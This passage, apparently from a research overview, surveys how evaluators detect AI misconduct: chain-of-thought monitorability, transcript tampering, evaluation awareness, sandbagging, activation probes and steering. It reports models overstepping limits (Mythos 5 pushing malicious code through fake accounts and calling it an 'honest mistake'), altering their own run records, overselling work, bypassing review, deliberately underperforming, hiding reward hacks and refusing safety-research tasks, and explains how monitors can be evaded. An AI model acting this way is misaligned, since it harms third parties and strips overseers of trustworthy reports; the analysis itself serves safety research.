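where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of those before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text) reason better without writing. One plausible explanation is that human texts often give a conclusion without the working, and a model can predict such a conclusion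 well only by doing some of the working internally.

This is awkward because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the correlation and calls on all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task the models can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

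OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture increase the ability too. The LessWrong post mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers several times. If a looped model runs its $L$ layers $k$ times before writing a token, it can perform up to $kL$ dependent steps without any text. Looping therefore raises the limit that Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on, so the argument holds for a looped model only for longer chains of thinking.

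### Control over the text

The other measure is whether a model can control its reasoning text on request. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues worked with OpenAI to build a set of tests for this called CoT-Control, described in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*. Each test combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome", or reason entirely in lower-case letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

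OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models on more than 13,000 such tasks. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They followed instructions about their final answers much more reliably, as Chen and colleagues found. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

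How reassuring these results are depends on how well they predict whether a model could keep a misaligned goal out of its reasoning. CoT-Control tests whether a model can follow an instruction about wording, which may be easier or harder. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats the score as an early warning, because models that get better at avoiding the word "chromosome" may also be getting better at keeping other things out of their reasoning.

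According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to. They still have trouble keeping this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures on how often models omit content this way in real use.

At least one model from another company exceeds the range OpenAI reported. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because CoT-Control did not yet exist.

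The evidence on what increases control is more mixed than the evidence on perplexity. In OpenAI's earlier study, larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can both increase control. These findings are compatible, since reinforcement learning covers many kinds of training and the earlier fall came from a seven-billion-parameter model that practised mathematics. But they mean that nobody can count on reinforcement learning to keep a model's reasoning candid.

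The danger is easier to see when training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. Cheng quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which researchers analysed a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the reasoning text. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designer did not intend) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change.

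Bayes' rule converts these percentages into the chance that a solution contains a hack when its reasoning is clean, meaning that it never mentions hacking. Suppose one solution in ten contains a hack and the reasoning behind honest solutions is always clean. Seeing clean reasoning then lowers the chance of a hack from 10% to about 1.2% at the start of training, but only to about 3.9% at the end. Clean reasoning is still useful evidence at the end, but the remaining risk is more than three times as high. Reasoning that does mention hacking is equally strong evidence at both stages, because under these assumptions it only accompanies solutions that contain a hack. Reading a chain of thought is therefore better for detecting misconduct than for ruling it out.

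OpenAI has committed to not putting such pressure directly on the reasoning of its leading models, but the reasoning has still become less revealing. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card (OpenAI's report on a model's tests and risks) as saying that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon.

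Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than UK AISI expected in May. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do what developers now use it for. The evidence so far is also compatible with a slower decline. Few people, if any, seem to expect the trend to reverse by itself.

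### Transcripts

If an agent deletes a file, the software that keeps the transcript records the command whether or not the agent mentions it. But only part of a transcript is independent of the agent in this way. The software also copies the agent's messages and reasoning, which the agent wrote itself. Tool results come from other programs, some of which may run on files the agent has edited.

Most of the evidence that summaries are misleading comes from transcripts. Epoch AI used them to find the unreported reruns, and Transluce defines overselling by comparing an agent's claims with the transcript of its session. If an agent could alter the transcript to fit its claims, researchers using Transluce's definition would classify the session as honest.

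*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The three investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research, did this work after the break-in at Hugging Face.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), which METR published in October, argues more generally that anyone who treats AI systems as potential adversaries should treat their transcripts, reasoning and actions as "untrusted input". In computer security, this means data that an attacker may have written and that a program has to check before relying on it. Rein applies the same standard to the tools that record and display what agents do, and wants developers to protect them as security-critical infrastructure. Many developers built such tools to find faults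 in software that doesn't try to hide them.

Rein also observes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding their misbehaviour. The recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other automatic records. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to the news article on the UK AISI report, OpenAI reported that agents based on GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter records of their own runs, but their reasoning about it remained readable, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning.

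It is hard to judge how reassuring this is, because known incidents are a biased sample. An agent that left little evidence would be less likely to be among them. The cases do show that systems capable of breaking into another company's servers can still write down what they are doing. For now, transcripts reveal many things that an agent's summary omits, so it is sensible to use them to look for misconduct and to keep the recording software outside the agent's permissions.

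Signed and append-only records can reveal whether anyone has changed an entry after the software stored it, but not whether the entry was true in the first place. In Epoch AI's test, such a record would have kept both the flattering write-up and the unreported reruns, but someone would still have had to read both.

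## Behaviour in tests and in real use

In a behavioural test, an evaluator sets up a situation and the system produces all the behaviour that is scored. A model that recognises the test can behave well until it ends, as a driver can slow down for a speed camera. Even a transcript that nobody can alter may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

How far such a test misleads depends on how often the model recognises it and how much that changes its behaviour. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, $r_1$ how often it misbehaves in those runs, and $r_0$ how often it misbehaves in the rest. The evaluator observes the rate

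$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

In real use the model should seldom think it is in a test, so its rate there will be close to $r_0$. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are equal, the test gives the right answer however often the model recognises it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Most published figures measure $q$, and few measure the gap between $r_1$ and $r_0$.

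### Spoken and unspoken awareness

A model verbalizes evaluation awareness when it writes, in its reasoning or its answer, that it may be in a test. A person or a model judge measures this by counting such remarks in the transcripts. The count can change for reasons that have little to do with awareness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made about 30% more of these remarks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the newer model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

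A model can be aware that it is being tested without showing it in its text. Researchers look for this awareness in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates to produce each token.

It is also possible to give a model finished transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview on LessWrong, describes a 2025 experiment of this kind with 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets. Its measure was the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" rating $s$ than a randomly chosen piece of real use:

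$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}})$$

When asked to tell tests from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, while guessing gives 0.5. A model that can tell the difference when asked may never think about it while working.

In Anthropic's 2025 behavioural audits, spoken awareness of being tested appeared 10 to 15% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1 to 3% in earlier models. By 2026, such awareness had led outside evaluators to begin doubting their own results. Apollo Research saw so much of it in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged temptations to misbehave.

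Anthropic's newest figures, from November 2026, cover both spoken and unspoken awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

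These percentages can't be combined with the older ones to show a trend. For Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic reported awareness in 7.6% of turns, not transcripts. If every transcript had ten turns, each with an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 55% of transcripts would show it at least once. The 43% figure also doesn't measure how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model might have refused a harmful request that it would otherwise have carried out, or merely chosen a different file to open first. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, and without one a reader can't tell how much to discount the model's good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does list among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

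### Sandbagging

A model that wants its developer to release it has a reason to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Apollo reported that Muse Spark sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) to preserve its deployment. A low score therefore proves very little, since the model may be holding back. A high score earned without cheating still proves at least that much ability, because a model can't show ability it lacks.

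A low score also has innocent explanations. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. After a poor result, an evaluator therefore has to distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that won't and one that ran out of compute. Giving the model more compute addresses the last possibility. For deliberate failure, the best remedy so far is training on correct examples, as in UK AISI's auditing game.

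High scores need checking too, because a model that recognises a benchmark can look for a shortcut. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Opus 4.6 searched for the benchmark's answers online and tried to decrypt them instead of solving the problems. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A transcript can expose such shortcuts because the agent has to act to take them, but sandbagging may only involve stopping early or overlooking something, which looks the same as an honest failure.

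### An incident in UK AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

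XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 122 runs of seven models, 19 actions went beyond what the evaluators had permitted. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some challenges were faulty because their instructions prohibited access to the network that the solution required. In 7 of 10 runs on these challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network.

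In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no real harm.

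The transcript recorded all of this but did not show what the model had believed. The researchers quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) were unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, ran models in it and asked them what they were allowed to do (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

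Mythos 5 again often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked it directly, Mythos 5 often said that such an attack would harm real people, but it attacked in those situations too.

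If the model attacked because it believed nobody was real, telling it otherwise should have made the attacks rarer. It didn't, which suggests that the belief was partly an excuse. The model may have distrusted what the researchers told it, and in a simulation it would have been right to. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. Whatever the reason, it concluded that its targets were simulated whether or not they were.

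A model that too readily believes it is in a simulation is dangerous in real use, because it may attack a real target that it thinks is fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A LessWrong post, *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, argues that the unreasonable belief is itself an alignment failure. It suggests that Claude learned to use unintended strategies partly from faulty training environments, where doing so harmed nobody.

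### Why newer models attacked less

Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the replays and said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious only because they recognised the evaluation.

The formula for $r$ shows why the attack rates alone can't decide between these explanations. Suppose an older model recognises the test in 20% of runs, attacks in 10% of those, and attacks in 60% of the others. Its overall rate is 50%. A newer model with exactly the same tendencies that recognises the test in 80% of runs would attack in only 20%. So would a better-trained model that attacks in 20% of runs whatever it believes. In real use, where neither model suspects a test, the first would attack in 60% of such situations and the second in 20%. (These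 numbers are invented, and UK AISI's actual rates may fit neither case.)

Researchers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If attacks are just as rare when the model doesn't mention a test, that supports better training as the explanation. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. The runs in which it becomes suspicious may also differ in other ways, for instance because the scenario took an odd turn that made an attack less attractive. For a cleaner comparison, researchers try to change only the model's awareness of the test by suppressing that awareness inside the model.

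Mythos 5 complicates the explanation based on awareness, because it used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave better because it thinks it is being judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The newer models' remarks about testing would explain their restraint only if most of those remarks were about being judged. Newer models are also not always more restrained. UK AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

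The replays are good evidence that Mythos 5 had a serious fault, since it misbehaved both in the original incident and in simulations of it. They are much weaker evidence that its successors no longer have it.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently in tests because they recognise them, evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. The LessWrong overview mentions that simply adding typing errors, or a remark such as "my teacher sent me this", drastically reduced models' awareness of being tested in one set of tests. It also describes a 2025 method by Xiong and colleagues that rewrites prompts to remove signs of testing while keeping their meaning. Across leading models of the time, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.49% and honest ones rose by 12.63%. The models thus behaved better when the prompts looked real, whereas most people worry that they would behave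 worse.

Tests of agents are harder to disguise, because an agent can inspect its surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, reconstructed some of its research activities and inferred who one of the agent's human operators was.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) tried to separate clues in the environment that suggest a test from clues in the task itself. The researchers simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company. They then took real tasks that UK AISI staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed anonymised summaries of them in the simulation. They asked models whether each transcript came from a test, or which of two transcripts looked more like a test.

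The replayed tasks differed from the real sessions mainly in their surroundings, and the models could not reliably tell them apart. The alignment tests used the same simulation but gave the agent different work. The models could still recognise these as tests when prompted, so they were detecting the unrealistic tasks rather than the simulated surroundings.

The tests gave three Claude models the chance to sabotage research meant to adjust the behaviour and autonomy of future models, and none of them did. The fuller technical report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), covers four models and also found no confirmed sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused some of the research tasks, giving reasons such as concern about their involvement in their own training. A model that refuses a task cannot secretly sabotage it, so the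 refusals reduced the number of informative runs. UK AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success.

Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* summarises a follow-up with four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, none of which began sabotage unprompted. The follow-up added a test in which the model takes over a task that is already partly sabotaged. Testers therefore don't have to wait for a model to start the sabotage, but the half-finished sabotage is one more feature of the test that is rare in real work.

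Better simulations may not stop models from recognising tests by their tasks, because opportunities for serious misconduct are rare in ordinary work. Suppose one session in a thousand is a test, and every test offers a chance to weaken a safety system, but only one real session in ten thousand does. By Bayes' rule, a session offering such a chance has about a 91% probability of being a test, even if it looks perfectly real. A model would need only a rough idea of these frequencies to become suspicious. Replaying real tasks avoids this as long as the tasks are ordinary, but then the evaluator learns only about ordinary conduct. OpenAI has done something similar with real user conversations, after removing identifying details. According to the overview, models could barely distinguish these tests from actual use.

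### Measuring real use

An evaluator can also examine what agents did for real users instead of staging a test. Zhang's study of about 8,600 coding sessions did this partly to get around evaluation awareness. As well as overselling, the study measured what Zhang calls monitor evasion, where an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. For example, some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them.

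Zhang's team chose the two behaviours after reading individual sessions. A model judge then used a rubric for each behaviour to mark whether it was present, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions, about the same as the 1.8% for severe overselling. In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions the rate was 0.0%, which means at most one session. The results can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

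Rates this low depend heavily on the judge. If $\pi$ is the true share of sessions with severe misconduct, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of innocent sessions that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{flagged share} = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

With $\pi$ at 1%, $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 1%, the judge would flag 1.9% of sessions, and more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang's team knew of this risk and refined the rubrics particularly to avoid false alarms in severe cases. That makes the flagged cases more credible, but the judge probably misses some cases as a result. The judge also reads only the transcript, so it can't catch misconduct that left nothing suspicious there.

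Real traffic has an advantage over any staged test because a model can look good in it only by behaving well, or at least appearing to, in every session that someone might examine. Good behaviour with real users is what the evaluator wants. An evaluator can still miss misconduct that the judge can't recognise and misconduct that a model saves for rare opportunities. If a behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and by then it has already happened to a real user.

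### Incidents as evidence

A published incident is the most extreme form of this evidence. The system cannot easily fabricate it, because other people hold part of the record. In the UK AISI case, for example, the maintainer had received the emails and the code was on a public site. The incident also shows what a model did when the consequences were real, whatever it believed at the time. A single case can refute a claim that a model would never do such a thing.

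UK AISI's security team noticed the incident because data was leaving the network, a sign that did not depend on anything the agent wrote about itself. But incidents can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

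Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is more reassuring than the first search, though a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by August UK AISI had also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

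Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. Nine in 43 is more useful, but it applies only to one model in one kind of test with its safeguards off. Incident counts also depend on disclosure. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have worse models than one that does neither, so a short list of incidents may reflect good conduct, poor detection or a decision not to publish.

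Incidents can still change a developer's overall judgement. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

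## Activations and weights

To check whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, a developer can examine its internals. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. For each token, the model combines the weights with the text so far to produce activations, which are a new list of numbers at each layer, often several thousand long.

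Evaluators hope that activations are harder to fabricate than text. The developer's software copies them directly from the running model instead of relying on the model to report them. A model can get past someone reading its reasoning just by writing something innocent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model would have to control what its internal representations encode to get past a monitor that reads its activations.

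Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which activations helped explain an error. During training, the model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² but kept writing 48. Researchers traced the 48 to a pattern of activations that was already present when the model processed the problem statement, which suggested that it had memorised the wrong answer. Training records supported this interpretation by showing that training had mistakenly rewarded 48. Usually no such record exists to confirm what a pattern means, so the usefulness of activations depends on how well the evaluator interprets them.

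### How a linear probe works

The commonest way to interpret activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one property, such as whether a statement is false. The evaluator first runs the model on many statements labelled true or false and saves the activations $h$ from one layer. A standard statistical method then finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that make

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

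as close as possible to 1 for the false statements and 0 for the true ones, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of ability. Finally, the evaluator calculates $p$ for new cases and flags those above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the method gave $w = (3, -1)$ and $b = -2$. A new statement with activations $(1, 0.5)$ would get $w \cdot h + b = 0.5$ and a score of 0.62, while one with activations $(0.2, 0.5)$ would get a score of 0.13. Real probes do the same calculation with thousands of activations. According to *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026), probes take little compute to run, and leading developers already use them as safeguards.

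A probe that separates the examples well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations along a direction, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 to find out how much its awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. The researchers recorded its activations for pairs of prompts and subtracted one set from the other. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the second an AI simply having a conversation. The difference between the two is a vector $v$ that should represent awareness of a test. While the model worked, the researchers replaced its activations with

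$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They chose roughly the highest strength that didn't make the output degenerate. They tried four such vectors, along with control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, because pushing activations in any direction might change behaviour.

In automated audits, suppressing the testing-versus-conversation vector reduced the model's remarks about being tested. It also moderately increased the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, to above the ordinary rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. The model mainly became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). Self-preservation and unprompted deception increased less. The other three vectors had much smaller effects.

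In separate tests, the researchers gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research. Misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector they suppressed. Scores on two biology tests also didn't change, so there was no sign of sandbagging on those tests.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than its test results suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also do this with real users, and the steered results would overstate how often it helps with misuse. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the second interpretation shouldn't be hard to test. One test would be to measure how often the model treats harmful requests from real users as possible tests.

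To check for unspoken awareness in the blackmail test, the researchers applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript. They counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The near-zero blackmail rate is therefore weaker evidence of how a model that suspects nothing would behave.

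The formula for $r$ in the discussion of behavioural tests shows how much this can matter. If steering lowers the share of runs in which the model suspects a test from $q$ to $q'$ and changes nothing else, misbehaviour rises by

$$(q - q')(r_0 - r_1),$$

whereas removing all suspicion would raise it by $q(r_0 - r_1)$. If $q$ fell from 90% to 50%, for example, the experiment would reveal only 44% of the full effect.

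Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression again made Claude Mythos Preview more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. As cheema complained, there is almost no estimate of the effect for the November models.

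### Whether models can shift their own activations

If a model could control its own activations, they would lose much of their advantage over text as an evaluation signal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in 2025, tested this by asking models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. It measured how closely the activations aligned with a vector for that word, and found that models could shift their activations towards that vector.

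In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score calculated from it. They gave models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 256 example sentences, each labeled 0 or 1. The label depended on the sentence's activations along some direction, such as that of a probe for morality. In the explicit task, the model had to write a new sentence that matched a given label. In the implicit task, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could match the label only by processing it differently.

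They measured control with Cohen's $d$,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average activations along the direction when the model aims for label 1 and label 0, and $s$ is the typical spread within each group. The models had some success at both tasks, but the implicit effect was much smaller. Control was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers, and for directions with a clear meaning. In the explicit task, Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range.

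Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could do this without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, it can write another kind sentence. Even when the researchers supply the sentence, the activations may reflect the kind sentence the model was planning to write. Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. Their models repeated one sentence for 50 turns and saw only a score after each turn. The score rewarded opposite activations in different sessions. Of 120 comparisons of activations or the models' own descriptions of the sentence, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small, with $d$ below 0.5 for activations, and they varied greatly between models and datasets.

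Baldelli and colleagues tested the objection by having one model write sentences and taking the score from another model's activations. When models wrote freely, Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5 27B moved its own by 11. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they didn't need special access to themselves. With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control, and the other three produced differences of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. The researchers then used sentences that safety monitors would flag, such as deceptive answers. No model learned to lower the average score across six monitors, though one could raise it slightly.

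Baldelli and colleagues ran every session both with and without telling the model how they calculated the score, and the explanation rarely helped. Kowalski and colleagues used no scores. They asked 25 open-weight models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a named concept such as bread. In Llama 3.1 8B, "think" raised the concept's signal by about 14 standard deviations of its ordinary variation, while "do not think" lowered it by only 0.4. In most of the nine models they tested with probes, the probes flagged nearly all the "think" trials at a 1% false-alarm rate. They flagged only 5 to 21% of the "do not think" trials. A tool that translates activations into words named the concept in 32% of "think" trials and in none of 500 "do not think" trials.

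Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can hide a concept from activation monitors. This seems too strong, because copying a sentence doesn't require representing bread. If the model stops representing it, a low reading is correct. A model that deceives someone presumably has to keep using some representation of the truth or of its plan, and the copying task doesn't test whether it could hide a concept it was using. In a related experiment, Gemma 3 27B kept an unrelated concept active while factoring polynomials, with no loss of accuracy. This shows that it can add a signal while working, but doesn't show that it can hide one it needs.

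The evidence doesn't yet show a clear trend in control as models become more capable. In Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the most control overall, and newer models in a family usually scored lower. But Qwen3.6 27B, which scored near the bottom of that benchmark, was one of the three models that showed some control in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence experiment. Control increased during the training of two Olmo models, although nobody trained them for it. All these results come from open-weight models, and most of the leading closed models are more capable.

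### Where a probe's labels come from

Even if a model can't influence its activations, a probe can still measure the wrong thing, because its training labels come from a source other than the activations. Baldelli and colleagues trained their truthfulness monitors on true and false statements, but whether a model is lying depends on what it believes. They trained their deceptiveness monitors on pairs of honest and deceptive dialogues and tested them partly on role-play. A model that plays a liar on request may have little in common with one that deceives the person it is working for.

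The monitors for deceptiveness were also the least accurate, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.82 for the eight models, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for formal style. At an AUC of 0.71, an honest case scores higher than a deceptive one in 29% of pairs. Scores also drifted by tens of points when a model repeated the same sentence over a session, so a threshold that works at the start of a conversation may fail later. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of such monitors, which rely on patterns in the text and transfer poorly to new kinds of text.

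Evaluators could instead take labels from transcripts of real misconduct, but they would label any deception that left no trace in the transcript as honest, and the probe would learn to do the same. Training a model to misbehave gives more certain labels, because the researchers know what they trained it to do, but the model may learn only the conditioned reflex that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn about. Reliable examples of strategic deception would make a much better probe, but evaluators need the probe because they have no reliable way to find such examples.

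Steering vectors have the same weakness. All four of Anthropic's vectors came from prompts meant to separate tests or fiction from reality, but only one had much effect on the audits. The label "evaluation awareness" describes the prompts used to produce a vector, and the vector may also capture other differences between those prompts.

Some methods find directions without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Researchers work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it most. Anthropic uses these features to see what changes between versions of a model during training. It found a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nothing particularly concerning for Opus 4.6. The method can reveal changes that nobody thought to train a probe for, but the name of each feature is still an interpretation.

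### Training against a probe

A developer with a working deception probe might want to use it in training by penalising the model whenever the score is high. If $L$ is the quantity that training tries to reduce, this means

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda p,$$

where $p$ is the probe's score and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Training can lower $p$ by making the model less deceptive. It can also lower $p$ by changing the weights so that the model represents deception along some direction other than $w$. Both changes reduce the penalty, and the probe can't tell the developer which one happened.

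This can happen even if the model cannot control its activations, because training makes the change. Baldelli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide harmless concepts from activation monitors, and it learned to evade monitors it had not encountered in training. Replacing a spoiled probe with a new one may therefore not be enough. Something similar happened in Google's small training run for Gemini 4 Argon, where pressure on the reasoning text made hacks harder to see but not rarer.

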